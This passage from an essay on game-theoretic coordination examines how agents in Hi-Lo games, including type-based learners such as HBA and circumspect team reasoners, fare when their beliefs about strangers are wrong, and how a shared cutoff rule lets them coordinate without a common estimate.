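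Adding partners who look for the best joint plan achieves very little if the agent trains on a single game. In Hi-Lo such a partner always chooses high, and the agent can't distinguish it from one who does so out of habit. The games have to vary, with new payoffs, labels and roles each time, so that no habit predicts what the partner will do. The agent can then match its partner only by working out the best plan and doing its part, and by Pacuit and Roy's theorem doing so is a best response. In games like those it trained on, it would act as a team reasoner does.

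But the agent would still have learned only to go along with its partners' plan, even a bad one. To learn to choose the plan, it needs partners that change when it does. Copies of the agent do this, since every adjustment to the agent also applies to them. Wang, Durugkar and colleagues proposed a training goal that combines games with copies and games with outsiders. It scores whole plans and allows for partners who won't follow them.

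Having the right goal doesn't guarantee that training reaches it. Reinforcement learning improves a policy in small steps and doesn't compare "both high" with "both low" directly. Two copies that each choose high with probability x in Hi-Lo earn 2x² + (1 − x)² on average. Raising x slightly increases this payoff only if x is already above one third, so copies that start with a strong leaning towards low will drift to always choosing low. With payoffs of ten and nine, the threshold is about 0.47, so a mild leaning towards low is enough to cause this. Benefactors can also get stuck on low, because no small change is an improvement. A designer can reduce the risk by starting training several times and keeping the best result, which amounts to comparing the plans herself.

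A plan that an agent learns by training with copies of itself is useful with strangers only if other people's agents arrive at a plan that fits. Jha and colleagues found encouraging evidence in a small game, where agents that had trained separately, each with its own copy, still worked well together once the situations varied enough. Their agents never trained with outsiders, however, while Wang, Durugkar and colleagues included outsiders but kept to a fixed set of tasks. An agent trained with both outsiders and varied situations would be a much better candidate for a learned circumspect team reasoner. We could test this by telling the agent what share of its partners are outsiders, giving it Hi-Lo games with payoffs it has never seen, and checking whether it switches from high to low at the point where low becomes the better plan for the pair.

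## What happens when the beliefs about partners are wrong

A circumspect team reasoner relies on ω, a type-based agent on its list of types and its prior, and a trained agent on the partners its designers created. Any of these can be wrong about a stranger. How much the error matters depends partly on what we want from the agent, since "robust" can mean that it does well on average over the partners it can expect to meet, gets a tolerable result with even the worst partner, or recovers after misjudging someone.

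An agent can have one of these qualities without the others. Suppose a game of Hi-Lo with payoffs of 2 and 1 lasts ten rounds, and the designers expect 90% of partners to always choose high and 10% to always choose low. The table gives total payoffs.

| Agent | Average over expected partners | Partner who always chooses low | Worst possible partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always chooses high | 18 | 0 | 0 |
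| Opens with high, then repeats the partner's last choice | 18.9 | 9 | 0 |
| Chooses high at random, one time in three | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |

The agent in the middle row recovers from a wrong guess after one round, but it earns nothing with a partner who alternates between low and high, starting with low. The agent in the bottom row has the best worst case because it does equally badly with every partner.

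### The cost of a wrong ω

Suppose a machine always team reasons, and every partner who doesn't team reason chooses low. The possible thresholds for this game were one third, one half and two thirds, so the machine chooses low if it believes ω is 0.3 and high if it believes ω is 0.7, whichever threshold applies.

Suppose ω is 0.9 but the machine believes it is 0.3 and so chooses low. If its team-reasoning partners know the true value, they choose high, and the machine matches only the one partner in ten who doesn't team reason. If they share its mistake, everybody chooses low. Suppose instead that ω is 0.3 but the machine believes it is 0.7 and so chooses high. If its team-reasoning partners know the true value, they choose low, and the machine never matches anyone. If they share its mistake, they choose high, and the machine matches three partners in ten.

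| True ω | Machine believes | Payoff if team-reasoning partners know the truth | Payoff if they share the mistake | Payoff if nobody is mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

The loss is larger when the machine alone is wrong about ω than when the other team reasoners share its mistake. If the machine's estimate of ω is too low, the loss is 3ω − 1 when it alone is wrong and 2ω − 1 when the mistake is shared. If its estimate is too high, the losses are 1 and 1 − 2ω respectively. In each case, the difference is what the machine would have earned by matching the other team reasoners.

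This difference is largest, relative to the loss from a shared mistake, when the two options are nearly equal. With payoffs of 10 and 9 and a true ω of 0.95, the machine can expect 9.5 from aiming for high. If all the team reasoners believe that ω is 0.85, they settle on low and get 9, a loss of only 0.5. If only the machine believes it, the machine gets 0.45 on average.

Having the correct belief doesn't help either if the other team reasoners are wrong. If ω is 0.9 and they believe it is 0.3, a machine that knows the true value chooses high and gets nothing, while one that shares their mistake gets 1. The machine needs to predict whether its partner will choose high, and the true ω is a good guide to that only if the partner believes it too.

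Many errors are harmless. A machine that believes 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 makes the right choice, and with payoffs of ten and one, so does a machine that believes 0.3. An error matters only if it puts the belief on the wrong side of the threshold, so the designer should worry most about games whose threshold is close to her estimate.

### When HBA's beliefs become correct

A type-based agent can recover from a wrong prior by learning from its partner's actions. Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's predictions become accurate if the partner keeps one type throughout, that type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a positive probability. After enough rounds, the probability that HBA gives to any continuation that could really happen is within any chosen percentage of the true one, however small.

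An agent can predict its partner's actions correctly without identifying his type. Albrecht and colleagues describe two types who both cooperate if the agent cooperated in the previous round. After a defection, one has a 10 per cent chance of defecting for ever, and the other has a 50 per cent chance. An agent that always cooperates learns nothing about which type it has met. If it defects once and the partner then defects for ever, the odds are five to one that he is the less tolerant type. The odds stay there because both types behave identically from then on.

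The guarantee also fails if the partner's type changes. Suppose the two types on the list are "always A" and "always B", and the partner switches between them at random from round to round. Once he has played both actions, each action has ruled out one type, so both types have a probability of zero and Bayes' rule gives no answer. HBA's additive version can learn the correct proportions in this case. Albrecht and colleagues prove that it does so whenever, in the long run, the types stop choosing at random and no two of them choose the same action. Without that condition, it can be wrong even about a partner who never changes. If the list contains "always A" and a type that picks A or B at random, and the partner always plays A, the additive version eventually gives the correct type a probability of only two thirds.

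With several partners, HBA also normally assumes that their types are independent, as the circumspect schema does when it uses a single ω. If two partners always have opposite types, an additive agent that judges each separately assigns a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations, although two never occur. Albrecht and colleagues address this by keeping probabilities for combinations of types, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of partners.

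### When the right type isn't on the list

All these results assume that the partner's real type is on the list, which a designer can't expect with strangers. Albrecht and colleagues ask when a wrong list does no harm. In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent must choose the same side once. Its list contains "always right" and "left, right, right, repeated". Both are wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict right in the second round, so the agent succeeds by then whichever type it thinks more likely. If the list instead contains only "right, left, repeated", the agent chooses the opposite side from its partner in every round, always expecting to succeed.

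They call a list *critical* if it can trap the agent in this way when the agent believes its action can complete the task but a different action really would. If a list isn't critical, and the agent chooses only actions that an agent who knew the partner's type might choose, the two are equally likely to finish the task. They also give a stricter condition under which the two are equally likely to finish by any given time, and standard software can check it. But the check compares the list with the partners' true types, so a designer can run it only for partners she has already thought of. The analysis also deals only with finishing a task, and in Hi-Lo a pair can match on either option.

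In Hi-Lo, a wrong list does no harm as long as the agent still judges correctly whether the partner chooses high more than one third of the time. The types in the three-type list choose high with probabilities 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5. If the partner chooses high 60 per cent of the time, no type matches him, but the agent comes to believe he is the random type and correctly chooses high. If he chooses high 25 per cent of the time, the random type is still the closest match in the long run. The agent therefore keeps choosing high and expects to earn 1 a round, but earns 0.5 on average, while choosing low would earn 0.75.

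The posterior can't reveal this mistake, because it only compares the types on the list with one another. Albrecht and colleagues add a statistical test. For every action the partner takes, the agent also draws an imaginary action from its hypothesis. It scores how well the real and imaginary records fit the hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the gap between the scores is larger than chance would plausibly produce, which it estimates from further imaginary records. In the example, 100 rounds would contain about 25 highs where the hypothesis predicts 50, give or take 5, so the agent would soon know that something was wrong.

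In simulations of 10,000 rounds with partners whose choices didn't depend on the agent's, the test of the agent's hypothesis about its partner was often correct nearly 100 per cent of the time. It used 50 imaginary records and took less than 10 milliseconds a round. When partners reacted to the agent, the test usually kept a true hypothesis but often failed to reject a false one, because the agent's own choices never prompted the behaviour that would have exposed the error. The test caught more false hypotheses when the agent chose at random, but random choices make it harder to cooperate with a partner.

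An agent that has rejected its types still needs a way to choose actions. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) gives it several strategies of its own to choose from, and estimates the value of each by combining the average payoff the strategy has earned so far with the payoff the types predict for it. The weight on the prediction is a measure of confidence in the types, calculated by dividing the probability they gave to each observed action by the highest probability they gave to any action. In the paper's experiments, this method improved several standard learning algorithms when the list of types contained the partner's type or a similar one, and otherwise did about as well as the algorithms alone.

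The confidence measure has a flaw that they acknowledge, and it affects the example above. The random type gives high and low the same probability, so the ratio is 1 whatever the partner does. As the agent comes to believe in that type, its confidence approaches 1, and it trusts the predicted payoff of 1 per round however often its actual payoffs contradict it. The statistical test would be a better guide here.

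### How much the prior matters

If the partner's real type is on the list, a few rounds of evidence usually outweigh the prior, so we might expect the prior to make little difference in a long game. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) tested this in 78 repeated games with two players and two actions each. It compared ten ways of setting the prior for HBA, whose list of ten types always included the partner's real one. Some partners were also learning how HBA behaved, and those matches lasted 10,000 rounds.

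HBA often identified its partner within three to five rounds, and usually within twenty. Its long-term payoffs still depended on the prior, and many of the payoff differences were statistically significant. The prior determined HBA's first few moves, and partners who reacted to those moves changed the course of the game. By the time HBA had identified its partner, the partner had already formed expectations about HBA.

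Planning further ahead sometimes reduced the effect of the prior and sometimes increased it. An agent that plans far enough ahead can see that it started badly and steer the partner towards something better. But some types differ only in what they do many rounds later. An agent with a short horizon treats these types alike and opens with the same move whatever its prior, while the opening move of an agent with a longer horizon may depend on its prior.

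Some priors did consistently better than a uniform prior. HBA earned more with a prior that favoured the types it could do best with. This prior weighted each type by the tenth power of the payoff available with it, so in the 2/1 game it would make "always high" 1,024 times as likely as "always low". A prior that favoured the types whose partners did best produced higher and fairer joint payoffs. A prior that favoured a random half of the list had no consistent effect, so the gains didn't come from concentrating the probability on fewer types.

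Albrecht and colleagues compare this to optimism in the face of uncertainty, a well-known principle in machine learning. Optimism makes sense in a repeated game of Hi-Lo. With partners who follow a fixed rule, an agent that wrongly opens with high and corrects itself in the next round loses 1, while one that wrongly opens with low loses 2. In a single round the agent can't correct itself, so a prior of 1,024 to 1 would be reckless. The experiments also gave HBA the correct type in every game, and optimism would be riskier for an agent that might never find out it was wrong.

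They also calculated some priors to limit the agent's largest expected loss over the types on the list. With "always high" and "always low", the prior on "always high" would be two thirds. An agent that minimises its largest regret also chooses high two thirds of the time in a single round. But HBA needs a probability of only one third to choose high, so with this prior it opens with high every time.

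### Playing safe

The agent that chooses high one time in three uses no beliefs about its partner. If it chooses high with probability x, it expects 2x with a partner who chooses high and 1 − x with one who chooses low. The lower of these two payoffs is highest when they are equal, at x = ⅓, and the agent then gets two thirds on average with any partner. Game theorists call this a *maximin* strategy because it maximises the minimum expected payoff.

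With a partner who always chooses high, the agent gets its guaranteed 2/3 a round, which is 4/3 less than it would get by always choosing high. That is more than the mistaken machine whose partners know the true ω, which earned 0.1 or nothing, but less than a machine that shares its partners' pessimism, which earned 1. By the agent's own beliefs, the mixture never has a higher expected payoff than both pure choices. Always choosing high is better if the agent thinks the probability that its partner chooses high is above 1/3, and always choosing low is better if it thinks the probability is below 1/3. The agent has a reason to mix only if it can't or won't put a probability on the partner's choice.

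In Hi-Lo, worst-case reasoning also treats a partner as if he were an opponent. Mixing protects the agent against someone who predicts its choice and avoids it, but a partner in Hi-Lo who could predict the choice would match it, and an agent that always chose high would then get 2. The mixture gives the partner no reason to prefer either option, because if he learns that the agent chooses high one time in three, he expects two thirds from both. If both agents play this way, they are in the mixed equilibrium, which nobody proposes as the answer to Hi-Lo.

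Caution is more attractive over many rounds, when the agent can learn as well. Suppose it trains for ten-round games with partners who always choose high and partners who always choose low. It can open with low and then repeat its partner's last choice, which earns 18 with the first kind and 10 with the second, and no strategy has a better worst case. *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) contains a proof about how far such a guarantee extends to unfamiliar partners. If every new partner is within a distance ε of some training partner, the agent's worst score is at least its worst score in training minus

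ε × T² × ρ ÷ 2

where T is the length of the game and ρ the largest payoff in a round. In the ten-round game this deduction is 100ε, so the guarantee disappears once ε reaches 0.1. A distant partner can indeed reduce the agent to nothing, for example by alternating between high and low, starting with high. Training against the worst case therefore protects an agent from the worst partner its designers came close to imagining. Albrecht and colleagues suggest a more limited use of maximin, as a default for an agent that has repeatedly rejected its types. Such an agent pays for caution only once it has evidence that it doesn't understand its partner.

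### Pessimism that confirms itself

An agent with a low ω chooses low, and the partner may take that as evidence that the agent does not team reason. Suppose Ann and Bob both team reason, but Ann's initial ω is 0.3 and Bob's is 0.8. Both assume that a team reasoner chooses high nine times in ten and anyone else one time in ten. Ann never updates her estimate, so she chooses low every round. After one round, the probability Bob gives to Ann being a team reasoner falls from 0.8 to 0.31, so he switches to low. After her second low, it falls to about 0.05. If Ann looks back after ten rounds, she sees that Bob chose high once and low nine times, and concludes that she was right about him. She has earned 9, but would have earned 20 if both had chosen high in every round.

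Faster learning by Ann doesn't necessarily help. Suppose she updates after every round, as Bob does. When he chooses high and she chooses low in the first round, her estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.79 and his falls to 0.31. In the second round she chooses high and he chooses low, which returns both estimates to where they started. As long as each acts on their own estimate, they keep swapping choices and never match.

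Team reasoning gives a better plan when Ann and Bob apply it to the whole game instead of one round at a time. A mismatch means that one of them chose high, so a sensible plan is for both to choose high after the first mismatch and give up only if mismatches continue. Ann then joins Bob in choosing high in the second round. If her partner always chooses low, a player loses a payoff of 1 for each extra round she tries high. But the plan works only if each expects the other to think of it.

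If Bob had remembered that team reasoners with a low ω also choose low, he might not have lowered his estimate. But if both players start at 0.3 and remember this, they learn nothing from each other's low choices and keep choosing low, although neither has found a new reason to be pessimistic.

An agent may escape by planning for what it might learn. In the version of HBA analysed by Albrecht and colleagues, the type probabilities change inside the futures that the agent imagines, so it can see that playing high early might reveal a partner who would follow. This improves on the version that never tried high in the copier game, but only if the agent looks far enough ahead. Suppose Ann and Bob have settled on low, and Ann gives a probability of 0.3 to Bob being a team reasoner who will switch to high for good once she has tried it. Trying high is worthwhile only if at least seven rounds remain,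 so an agent that plans five rounds ahead will never do it. *E-HBA* describes a harder case, an opponent in the Prisoner's Dilemma who cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. An agent with a short horizon will always defect against this opponent, even if it knows exactly whom it is playing.

An agent can't always recover from a bad first move. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner who adapts, even if each of those partners would cooperate with some fixed strategy. Two invented partners show how this can happen in Hi-Lo. Carol and Dave both choose low in the first round. Carol chooses high from then on if the agent's first choice was high, and Dave chooses low from then on if it was low. Otherwise, each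 chooses at random for the rest of the game, with a one-in-three chance of high in each round. Always choosing high works with Carol, and always choosing low works with Dave. But the agent can't tell them apart before its first move, and whichever move it makes, it loses the chance to coordinate reliably with one of them.

Carol and Dave are strange partners, because their grudges lower their own payoffs as much as the agent's. Loftin and Oliehoek conclude that a designer has to assume something about how partners adapt, and they discuss the assumption that partners adapt rationally to the agent's behaviour. This assumption is reasonable in Hi-Lo, since a partner who wants to match would go back to high once the agent had chosen it for a while.

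### Strangers without a shared ω

The strongest objection to circumspect team reasoning is that strangers are the people least likely to meet its conditions. The schema requires team reasoners to have conditional common knowledge of the best protocol, which normally depends on ω. Two strangers, or two programs by different designers, may have quite different estimates of ω and no way to compare them. The table of mistaken machines shows the losses that can result.

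Partners need more than the same estimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* describes students who each know that their instructor will be late, but who may each think that nobody else knows. When one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. *Modeling Human Ad Hoc Coordination* (2016) studies some of the many cases between these two with a story about a baker and a butcher. A messenger boy might bring the baker the day's price without having seen the butcher, or say that he has already been to the butcher's shop, or say that he is going there next. In another version, a loudspeaker announces the price to everyone.

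In theory, the intermediate cases can be very different from the loudspeaker. Ariel Rubinstein showed that players with any finite number of levels of "I know that you know" may behave quite differently from players with common knowledge. But people seem not to notice the difference. *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) gave participants in an experiment various levels of shared knowledge and found that they tried to coordinate anyway, and that a moderate number of levels was practically indistinguishable from common knowledge. This weakens the objection as a claim about how people behave, but not as a claim about when they are right to try to coordinate, since they may fail without enough shared knowledge.

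A defender of the schema can first point out that its fourth premise is about the protocol and doesn't mention ω. Two team reasoners who put ω at 0.4 and 0.8 will still both find that high is best in a game with payoffs of ten and one, and each can be fairly sure that the other does too. For machines, a designer or regulator could also do what the student did, by publishing the proportion of team-reasoning programs in a pool and having every such program read the notice. Neither reply helps two strangers without a notice in a game whose threshold is close to their estimates.

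The best reply is that a protocol can tell each player what to do for each estimate she might have. Suppose every team reasoner starts with no idea of the value of ω, makes a private estimate with a small error that is equally likely to be in either direction, and follows the rule "choose high if your estimate is above c". A player whose estimate is exactly c thinks that a team-reasoning partner is equally likely to be above or below it. She therefore expects her partner to choose high with probability c/2, and high is her best response if c/2 is more than one third. If c is below two thirds, players just above the cutoff would do better to choose low, and if c is above two thirds, players just below it would do better to choose high. Two thirds is therefore the only cutoff that no player near it would do better to ignore.

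This is Bacharach's ex ante threshold, and the two also agree for other payoffs, because c/2 = b/(a + b) gives c = 2b/(a + b). It is also the best cutoff for the pair, since aiming for high is worth more than aiming for low exactly when ω is above it. So team reasoners can follow Bacharach's recommendation without a common estimate of ω. They still need team reasoning, because if everyone chose low whatever their estimate, nobody would have a reason to change.

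Team reasoners still have to expect one another to use the same rule, to know the game's payoffs, and to make small errors that don't all go in one direction. This is much less demanding than agreeing on a number. The rule works less well close to the cutoff, where small errors put people on different sides. If ω is exactly two thirds, half the team reasoners choose high and half choose low, and a pair gets two thirds on average instead of the 1 it would get if all the team reasoners followed the same plan, high or low.
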